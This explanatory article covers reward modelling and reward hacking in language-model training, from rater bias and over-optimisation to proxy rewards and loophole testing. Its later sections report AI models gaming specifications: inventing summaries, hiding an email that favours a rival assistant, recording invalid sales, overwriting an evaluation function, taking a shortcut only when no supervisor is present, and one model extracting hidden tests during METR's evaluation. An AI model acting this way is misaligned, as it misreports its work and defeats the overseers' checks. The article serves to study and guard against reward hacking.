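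Echenique and colleagues weight each choice by a function of its response time and prove that the average converges to the true average difference in value. This works even if each rater makes only one choice and remains anonymous. In tests on simulated data and on a real dataset of choices between sooner and later rewards, a method that used only choices was still biased when it stopped improving. Their method did as well as one that was given the boundary in advance.

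The proof assumes that all raters share the same boundary. If some raters are hastier than others, the method may count their haste as strong feeling unless developers adjust for it. Standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include response times, so the method still needs testing on the data developers would use it for.

Measuring the strength of preferences also commits developers to a view about whose preferences should count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving full weight to strong preferences would help the low-income students, but catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If users quickly and strongly prefer a flattering answer, using response times to measure strength would make the case for flattery look stronger.

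### Expert and assisted raters

Giving raters better information can reduce the errors that pooling strengthens. If help with checking facts lowers each rater's chance of preferring a confident wrong answer from 60% to 40%, the chance that a majority of 25 raters is right rises from 15% to 85%. Helping raters improves the labels far more here than adding raters, because it changes which answer most of them prefer.

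*RLHS* (2025) tests a way to help raters judge advice whose quality becomes clear only later. In ordinary RLHF, raters have to predict how the advice will turn out, and the model can influence that prediction by sounding reassuring. RLHS simulates what happens after the user follows the advice, then collects feedback. In experiments that used AI-generated feedback in place of human ratings, models trained this way served users' underlying interests better than models trained on immediate feedback. The method depends on a realistic simulation, and developers must choose how far ahead to simulate, since advice to quit a job could look good after a week and bad after a year.

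Experts can notice faults that ordinary users miss. Some of OpenAI's testers did, although they complained about the model's tone and did not identify the sycophancy. Experts can also share biases, and somebody has to decide who counts as an expert. In the example with answers A, B and C, expertise might change people's rankings if those people were mistaken about the answers. If they wanted different things, developers would still have to choose between the majority's favourite and the answer that nobody ranks last.

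## Checking a reward model that fits its data

After fitting a reward model, developers usually test it on comparisons they kept out of its training data. If it predicts most of the raters' choices, it works on answers like those the raters saw. But training the language model then pushes it towards whichever answers score highest, and the raters may have seen very few of those, so a reward model can pass the test and still be unsafe to optimise.

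### A low average error with a high cost

Suppose a system can take two actions. The useful one has a true reward of 0.6 and makes up 99% of the data, and the reward model scores it correctly. The worthless one has a true reward of 0 and makes up the other 1%, but the reward model gives it a score of 1. The average error is

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

The reward model's average error looks excellent, but a policy that maximises the model's score always takes a worthless action and loses 0.6 each time. The average gives little weight to errors on rare actions, while the optimised policy depends only on which action scores highest.

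A low average error is enough when the data covers every action well. Let ε be the average error and m the rarest action's share of the data. If the policy picks a worse action over a better one, the errors on those two actions must add up to at least the difference in their true rewards. Each error counts towards the average with a weight of at least m, so

regret ≤ ε/m

In the example, ε and m are both 0.01, so the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. The average error would have to fall below 0.006 to guarantee that the useful action is chosen. If the worthless action made up 10% of the data, an average error of 0.01 would be low enough.

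*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves more general results that cover tasks with many steps. For suitable data, a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. Similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, as RLHF usually does.

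A language model can produce far more answers than any dataset contains, so m is effectively zero. Developers can lower scores that rest on little data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites a proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that this adjustment can succeed where ordinary fitting fails, but the proof also requires a condition on what the data covers.

How error is measured also matters, because two reward functions can be almost the same numerically and still rank every policy in the opposite order (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*). For example, if one function gives two actions rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 and another gives them −0.001 and 0.001, each action's reward differs by only 0.002, but the best action is different.

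### Spurious features

A reward model may overrate an answer because it relies on a feature that does not make the answer better. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the learned reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is the probability that an answer is acceptable, and s is a spurious feature, such as a confident tone, that the preference data rewards. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the reward follows acceptability. With α = 0.7, compare a good answer in a plain tone with a worse one in a very confident tone:

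good answer (q = 0.9, s = 0.1): 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66
worse answer (q = 0.6, s = 1): 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72

The worse answer wins even though the reward depends mostly on acceptability. It would lose only if α were above 0.75.

Gans also gives an example with α = 0.6, in which the starting model chooses among three answers.

| Answer | Starting probability (%) | Acceptability, q | Spurious feature, s | Reward, r |
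|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Gamed | 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

When developers draw pairs of different answers from the starting model, the reward model ranks 92% of the pairs correctly. All its mistakes involve the gamed answer, which is too rare in these pairs to lower the score much.

RLHF multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a smaller λ means harder optimisation. To measure how far the model has moved, researchers use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, K. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. K is 0 if nothing has changed. Applied to Gans's three answers, the formula gives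 these results:

| λ | Divergence, K | Gamed answers (%) | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 2 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 10 | 0.622 | 0.850 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 3.90 | 99.9 | 0.640 | 0.401 |

At first, training mostly replaces fair answers with good ones. Once the fair answers are almost gone, training can raise the reward further only by replacing good answers with gamed ones. The average reward rises in every row, so someone watching only the average would miss the decline in good answers.

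*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes simulated control tasks in which learned rewards had very low test error, but policies trained on them performed poorly by the true reward. Optimisation led the policies into situations that were unlike those in the preference data and had high learned reward but low true reward. Irrelevant features, noisy preferences and missing information about the situation all made the problem worse.

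Developers can test for a spurious feature by changing it in an answer and keeping the rest the same. In the example with α = 0.7, making the good answer sound completely confident raises its score from 0.66 to 0.93 without making it more acceptable. This check works only for features that someone thinks to test.

### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true reward changes as a policy is optimised against a proxy. Using human raters would have required a great many judgements, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained proxy reward models on its choices, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold reward. It first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, then declined.

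A curve of the form a√K − bK has this shape. It peaks when √K equals a/(2b) and returns to zero when K is four times as large. Developers can stop training near the peak, but they need to measure the true reward to find it.

The 2026 work on scaling laws asks how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In its simplified theory, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

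σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt.

Choosing the best of N random answers moves the policy by K = log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about log N − 1 for large N. If the answers' scores follow a bell curve, the best score is roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. The gain therefore grows roughly with the square root of K, which is why the formula contains a square root.

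The other term reflects what can be learned from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so even a perfect method can at most find the best of those 2pM. If p is 1%, a 500-fold increase in M, from 600 to 300,000, raises the maximum gain only from about 2.3σ to 4.2σ.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tests the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and chose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold reward grew in line with the square root of log M, although log M fitted some of the results almost as well. The same pattern appeared when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

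In the main experiment, every label agreed with the gold reward by construction, so the limit on performance came from how much the comparisons covered, not from wrong labels. The experiments used no human raters and didn't train the language model itself, so they may not predict where the peak lies in real training.

### When the true reward falls from the start

True reward does not always rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies in a model with so few possible outputs that the researchers could calculate the results exactly. One proxy overrated poor outputs that were rare at the start. Under that proxy, the true reward rose from the starting policy's 0.3085 to about 0.666 and then fell to 0.398. When the researchers instead selected the highest-scoring of several samples, the true reward rose to about 0.680 and then fell towards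 0.100.

The other proxy overrated a poor output that was already common, and both methods lowered the true reward from the start. The largest possible gap between proxy and true reward was 0.9 in both cases, so the size of the worst error did not determine how the true reward changed. A held-out test would probably catch the error on the common output, because that output would appear in many of the test comparisons, but it could easily miss the errors on rare outputs.

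*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal reasoning model's accuracy fell early in training. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. K, which measures divergence from the starting model, was still below 0.01, so a small divergence does not guarantee safety. After training, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly and corrected only 4 of its earlier errors. Its answers had also become 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

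*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model on the raters' choices without fitting a separate reward model. But according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, DPO and related methods get worse in a similar way when K is large.

### Refreshing the preference data

As training changes a model's answers, preference data about its earlier answers becomes outdated, so developers can collect labels on the current answers and refit the reward model. In the example with two actions, the trained policy always takes the worthless action, so raters see only that action in the new records. If these records make up half of the data, leaving the action's score at 1 would produce an average error of about 0.5. Refitting corrects the score, and the policy returns to the useful action.

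New labels on the current answers therefore fix errors caused by gaps in the data, but they don't change how raters judge answers. Suppose raters themselves give confidence a weight of 0.3, so the confident answer scores 0.72 and the better one scores 0.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters will prefer the worse answer in 51.5% of new comparisons, however many labels developers collect.

Relabelling the old answers can help if people's opinions or the relevant facts have changed, but it adds no information about the kinds of answers the model has only recently begun to give.

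To find out which problem they have, developers can take the answers that the current reward model scores highest and show them both to ordinary raters and to people with the time and knowledge to check them. If both groups reject these answers, the reward model has a coverage error, and new labels should help. If only the checkers reject them, the fault is in the labelling rule.

Refreshing the data appears to help less each time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes work in which updated human feedback slowed over-optimisation, with smaller gains in successive rounds. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wolf and colleagues with a similar result. The paper also warns that when one model both writes and evaluates answers, its evaluations drift from human judgement. Developers who use a model to relabel its own answers may therefore fail to correct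 even the coverage errors.

Another check is to train several reward models and look for answers they disagree on. This can expose guesses about unfamiliar answers, but reward models that share their pretraining tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a score is right.

### Several rewards that fit the same choices

More than one reward function can fit even unlimited data. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward that the person is pursuing. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything, for instance, explains any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

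*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. The true reward function is *partially identifiable* when the data rules out some reward functions but leaves more than one. This ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining reward functions lead to the same decision. For example, doubling every reward does not change which policy is best.

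Two reward models that fit the same comparisons can favour different choices when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a traveller prefers arriving early to arriving on time, and arriving on time to missing an appointment. The values of these outcomes might be 1, 0.9 and 0, or 1, 0.1 and 0. Both sets give the same ranking, so no number of error-free comparisons between the outcomes can distinguish them. Suppose also that one route always gets the traveller there on time, while another has equal chances of arriving early and of missing the appointment. The uncertain route is worth 0.5 on average, so it is worse than the reliable route if arriving on time is worth 0.9, but better if arriving on time is worth 0.1.

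Inconsistent choices can supply the missing information about how much the traveller cares. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the traveller would choose early over on time 52% of the time with the first set of values and 71% of the time with the second. Developers who "clean" the data by replacing each split with the majority's choice delete this evidence. But the evidence is only as reliable as the formula's description of how the traveller chooses. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

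The problem is harder when the reward is used in a new environment. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes during training. Rewards of 0 for both outcomes have the same average as rewards of 100 and −100, so a person's behaviour cannot show which pair is correct. If the first outcome has a 60% chance in the new environment, the average is still 0 for the first pair but 20 for the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of data, the learned reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever the new environment behaves differently. This result assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome as well as the action. Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

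Language model developers face a version of this problem when they choose a model to turn into a reward model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Christian and colleagues that reward models trained on the same preference data inherit different values from their pretraining. When the preference data leaves a question open, the reward model's answer can depend on the model that developers started with.

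### Assumptions about human error

Inferring what people want from what they do also requires an assumption about how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the link between a person's reward and behaviour a *planner*, which includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

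A reader who always clicks on celebrity stories could fit any of these descriptions:

| What the reader wants | How the reader chooses |
|---|---|
| Celebrity news | Picks the story that best serves this wish |
| To avoid celebrity news | Picks the story that worst serves this wish |
| Nothing in particular | Clicks on celebrity stories out of habit |
| To be informed | Usually chooses well but gives in to tempting headlines |

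All four descriptions predict the same clicks, so even a perfect click log cannot show which is right. Watching the reader in other settings may not help, because each description can include a planner that also accounts for what the reader does there. Without an assumption about the planner, a system cannot rule out regret at least half as large as the worst possible, whatever policy it follows.

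Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify the person's goal, because the simplest explanations include absurd ones. For example, a planner that ignores the person's wishes and reproduces the observed behaviour needs little more description than the behaviour itself. The explanation that people would find reasonable is more complicated, since it has to specify the person's biases. Reversing both the wish and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the reasonable one, but with the opposite goal. The argument is partly informal, because the length of a description depends on the language used to write it.

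Developers therefore have to add judgements about what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. A publisher might assume that readers' considered opinions reflect their wishes better than quick clicks do. That may well be true, but the publisher cannot establish it from the clicks.

### How wrong the assumptions can be

Researchers often assume that people choose the best action, or that they choose better actions more often according to a fixed formula. These assumptions don't have to be exactly right. In the formula for *Boltzmann rationality*, a number called the temperature sets how consistently people choose the better action. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that a wrong temperature is harmless, because it changes the scale of the inferred reward but not how that reward ranks policies.

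Other small errors can do great damage. Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. At 0.5, the rewards are nearly unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that for the common models of behaviour, any error in a person's assumed discount rate or in the assumed effects of their actions, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5.

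A reward with large payments that cancel out shows how this can happen. Suppose a program assumes that a person values a reward 5% less for each step of delay, when the true figure is 6%. One candidate reward pays 1,000 for entering a room and charges 1,000/0.95, or about 1,053, for leaving one step later. Under the assumed discount, a visit is worth

1,000 − 0.95 × 1,053 = 0

so the program can add these payments to any reward without changing the behaviour it predicts. Under the true discount, each visit is worth about 10.5. A policy that optimises this reward may keep entering a room that the person has no interest in. With larger payments, an even smaller error in the discount would do the same damage.

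Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preferences. If a person chooses A over B 50.1% of the time but the program records 49.9%, the program infers that B is better. This is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale, which does not account for how strongly people care. In practice it may do little harm, because someone who chooses almost at random may hardly care which option they get.

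These are worst cases, and a program that favours small rewards would be unlikely to infer rewards of 1,000 that cancel out. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the rewards a program can infer might avoid some failures, but the limits must not exclude the true reward. They also recommend combining behaviour with other kinds of evidence and examining the learned reward before relying on it.

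## Checking a written or automatic reward for loopholes

When someone writes a reward by hand or has a program compute it, there may be no training labels to clean. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced.

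In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players. The game counted every target correctly, so there were no incorrect records to fix.

DeepMind (2020) treats the CoastRunners points as a *shaping reward*, which rewards an agent for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping makes some goals easier to learn but can change which policy is best. One form that avoids this, called potential-based shaping, gives each position a value and makes the reward for each move equal to the change in value (ignoring any discount). If three positions in the lagoon had values of 10, 20 and 30, the rewards for a full circle would total 10 + 10 − 20 = 0, whereas the CoastRunners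 targets gave points again on every circle.

Even a small reward for an intermediate step can create a loophole. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy reward is M for reaching the final goal and M/20 for each step spent at a stepping stone. An agent that goes for the final goal then has to spend a long time in an ordinary state. If M is 100, staying at the stepping stone earns a proxy reward of 5 per step, which is better than going for the final goal whenever each trip takes more than 20 steps, even though the true reward for staying is −1 per step.

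### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies rewards that cover only some of the things people care about. Suppose a news site has ten hours of editing time to divide between headlines (h hours) and fact-checking (f hours). The true value is √h + √f, but the reward is only √h.

| Hours on headlines | Hours on fact-checking | Reward | True value |
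|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the site starts with one hour on headlines, the reward and the true value rise together until headlines and fact-checking get equal hours. After that, the reward keeps rising while the true value falls from 4.47 to 3.16. The last hour moved to headlines lowers the true value most because it removes the only fact-checking left.

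Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles at a fixed point, everything the reward omits ends up at its minimum. As long as any time is spent on fact-checking, the system can raise its reward by moving that time to headlines. This does no harm if the true value is h + f, because every division of the ten hours is worth 10. But if each extra hour on headlines adds less value than the one before, the system eventually loses more value from fact-checking than it gains from headlines.

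The loss in the table is limited because fact-checking can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can grow without limit if an omitted quantity can fall far enough and any sufficiently large change in the world is either impossible or undesirable. For example, suppose the true value is −e^(−h) − e^(−f), and the site can push f below zero by using up trust it has already earned. Moving from h = 5 and f = 5 to h = 15 and f = −5 keeps the total at ten but lowers the true value from −0.01 to −148.

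Designers also tend to leave out whatever is hardest to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender that affects four quantities: advertising revenue, which is easy to measure; content quality and content diversity, which are costly to measure; and community well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the reward covers only revenue and quality, and no quantity can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1.

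### When no proxy is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy reward is completely safe. They call a proxy *unhackable* if switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a true reward of 1 for each room it cleans.

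A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward but less true reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as each plan either includes a room or leaves it out. A plan with more proxy reward then includes at least one more of those two rooms, so its true reward is no lower even if it skips the kitchen.

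The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first policy has a higher proxy reward than the second (1 versus 0.9) but a lower true reward (1 versus 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. Policies that toss a weighted coin between the best and the worst behaviour show why, because they form a scale from worst to best. If the proxy and the true reward place some other policy at different points on this scale, they will disagree about whether it is better than a coin-tossing policy whose weight falls between those points. Considering only policies that are nearly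 optimal, or nearly free of randomness, doesn't avoid the problem.

The result does not cover a finite list of policies, such as the robot's eight possible sets of rooms. According to the original proof, a useful unhackable proxy always exists for such a list if at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition. If there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other, any proxy that does not score them equally must either match that ranking or reverse it. The corrected theorem requires the policies to differ in more than one direction, measured by how often they take each action in each situation.

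The definition of hackability is also very strict. It counts a pair of policies even if their true rewards are almost the same or training would never find either. It also counts cases where a policy has low proxy reward but high true reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They conclude that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking.

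*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it gets less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference robot cleans each room half the time, its true reward is 1.5. A robot that maximises the proxy for the attic and bedroom gets a true reward of at least 2, so the proxy passes this test although it fails the stricter one.

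### Flawed rewards and more capable agents

Experiments can show how much damage a flawed reward does in practice. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested nine flawed rewards, or proxies, in four simulated environments. Its larger models earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In its traffic example, designers want short journeys and little acceleration, because accelerating increases emissions. A proxy can give these two aims the wrong weights, measure one of them by an unsuitable quantity, or cover only part of the road network.

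"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) reports that optimising flawed proxy rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine cases. The other four show that a flawed reward can be harmless at the levels of capability tested. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly as the agents became more capable, so good results from a weak agent may not predict what a stronger one will do.

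### How often language models game specifications

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Giving angry customers a link for rating the conversation less often than friendly ones |
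| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a better email assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Coding (easy and hard problems) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Multiple choice, answers | Picking a wrong answer that the grader is said to favour |
| Multiple choice, actions | Picking a bad action that is said to earn a high reward |

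Some settings include a control. For example, the researchers also showed the email assistant a message recommending a new Slack assistant, and counted only the difference in how often the model hid the two messages. In the sales setting, the only valid sale is too small to reach the quota, so a model can reach the quota only by recording an invalid sale.

All the leading models in the comparison gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models all date from 2025, so their successors may behave differently.

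The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after *reasoning training*, which uses reinforcement learning to improve a model's step-by-step reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its starting level. The average increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones. Much of this training uses coding problems with automatic checks, so the models may have learned to exploit them. But before the training, some models could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability.

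More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models in this test gamed more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models gamed as often or more often with no reasoning.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues then tried two changes to the instructions. When they told models to skip an impossible data-entry task, the rate of gaming in that setting fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. A similar option to give up worked less well for coding. Telling models not to use the specific exploit reduced the overall rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It nearly eliminated gaming in the sales setting but made less difference in coding. This instruction is hard to use because developers rarely know every exploit in advance.

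In some of the settings, it is debatable what the user wants. A model that learns the grader favours a wrong answer might reasonably think it should give that answer. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks may be ambiguous, but note that in most settings at least one model had a low rate of gaming.

### Comparing the reward with a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced small game worlds with a visible reward that the agent learns from and a hidden performance score that it never receives. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), Çağatan and Zhao turned these worlds into text for language models. One is a simple boat race in which the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The hidden score reflects the intended goal, which is to complete laps.

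They first tested large models without training them on the task, then used reinforcement learning to train smaller ones on the visible reward. These are the results for the boat race, where a score of about 50 on the hidden measure is the most that completing laps can earn:

| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
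| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, after training | about 22 | about 0 |

The trained models earned almost as much visible reward as Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, but they stepped back and forth over a single arrow and made almost no progress around the track. Training improved both their visible reward and their hidden scores, which had been below −20 before training. But someone who looked only at the visible reward would have thought the models had nearly mastered the race.

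GPT-5-mini also fell into a loop, but this is weaker evidence of gaming because the prompt did not mention the goal or the reward, so the model may have been confused. Çağatan and Zhao respond that Qwen3-235B-Instruct still did worse when told to complete laps than Qwen3-235B-Thinking did without being told. That suggests the prompt wasn't the only problem, but it does not show that GPT-5-mini was pursuing reward.

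The loop in CoastRunners scored more than finishing the race, but this loop earned slightly less visible reward than laps did. The failure would therefore count as incomplete optimisation under Ng's comparison, which scores a better behaviour under the written reward. Çağatan and Zhao agree that the trained models found the loop at once and never tried a full lap. The reward is still poor, because only about two points separate a nearly perfect race from making no progress.

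In another of their worlds, the visible reward penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always penalizes it. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model earned about 40 in visible reward and 25 on the hidden score. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the use of the shortcut but didn't prevent it. A longer record of past moves, credit for individual steps and a bonus for varied outputs didn't prevent it either.

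Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration too, since the models never found the safe route. But when the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more visible reward, so even an agent that had explored every route would take it.

### Loopholes that training did not find

A reward can have loopholes that a model rarely learns to use. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI describes trying to produce hacking on purpose. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has a checker with a known weakness, and a separate secure checker tests whether a solution really works.

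The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on the weak checkers. They varied the exploits, the training settings and the number of attempts, but the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the weak and secure checkers' scores grew five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that gap came from genuine attempts that were wrong but passed the weak checker.

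EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When asked to look for exploits in the checkers, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in less than 5%.

The Qwen model in *Steering RL Training*, by contrast, learned to overwrite its evaluation function within about 100 steps. The same simple exploit was available on every problem in that experiment, while the exploits in EleutherAI's experiment varied, which may have made a general habit of hacking harder to learn. A developer who sees no hacking in one model therefore can't assume that the reward is safe for another.

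### Scoring runs that cheat

Gaming can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol submitted code designed to reveal hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

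| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success gives the model credit for working out an answer that it only found. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

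METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the usual rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

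METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was easy to see and that OpenAI had told METR about other incidents. If a later model appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

### A procedure for testing a reward

Developers can combine the methods in these experiments into a test of their own reward:

1. Before training, search for bad outputs that score highly.
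2. Choose a second measure of the intended goal and keep it out of training.
3. Increase the optimisation pressure in stages, and compare the reward with the second measure at each stage.
4. If the two diverge, score the intended behaviour under the written reward.

Developers can start looking for loopholes by testing outputs that take no skill to produce. In the data-entry setting, the program accepts any file with one entry of 200 to 500 characters per article, so an engineer could discover the loophole by submitting random letters. For less obvious loopholes, developers can ask a capable model to look for exploits, since EleutherAI's models found more of them when asked. They should search with several models and with all the tools the trained system will have.

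The second measure should not share the reward's weaknesses. For a coding task, it might be a more secure set of tests (which needs its own check for label errors), and for a news panel, it might be a quiz on what readers learned. This measure needs checking too, because a model can score well by accident. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's worlds, a tile can shut the agent down, and the hidden score is high if the agent does not avoid the shutdown. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it. Reading some of the model's attempts can reveal such accidents.

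Random samples can miss rare exploits. If 1% of outputs exploit a loophole, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none of them (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Developers should therefore also inspect the highest-scoring outputs, where successful exploits are more likely to appear. If developers repeatedly use the second measure to choose the best version of the system, they are optimising for that measure too, and they need a fresh one for the final test.

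Developers can raise the pressure before they train anything by generating N outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward. Suppose one output in a thousand uses an exploit that outscores every honest answer. The chance that the selected output is gamed is

1 − 0.999^N

which is 0.1% when N is 1, 9.5% when N is 100 and 63% when N is 1,000. During training, developers can save the model at regular intervals and measure each version both ways. They should also repeat the test with larger models and more reasoning.

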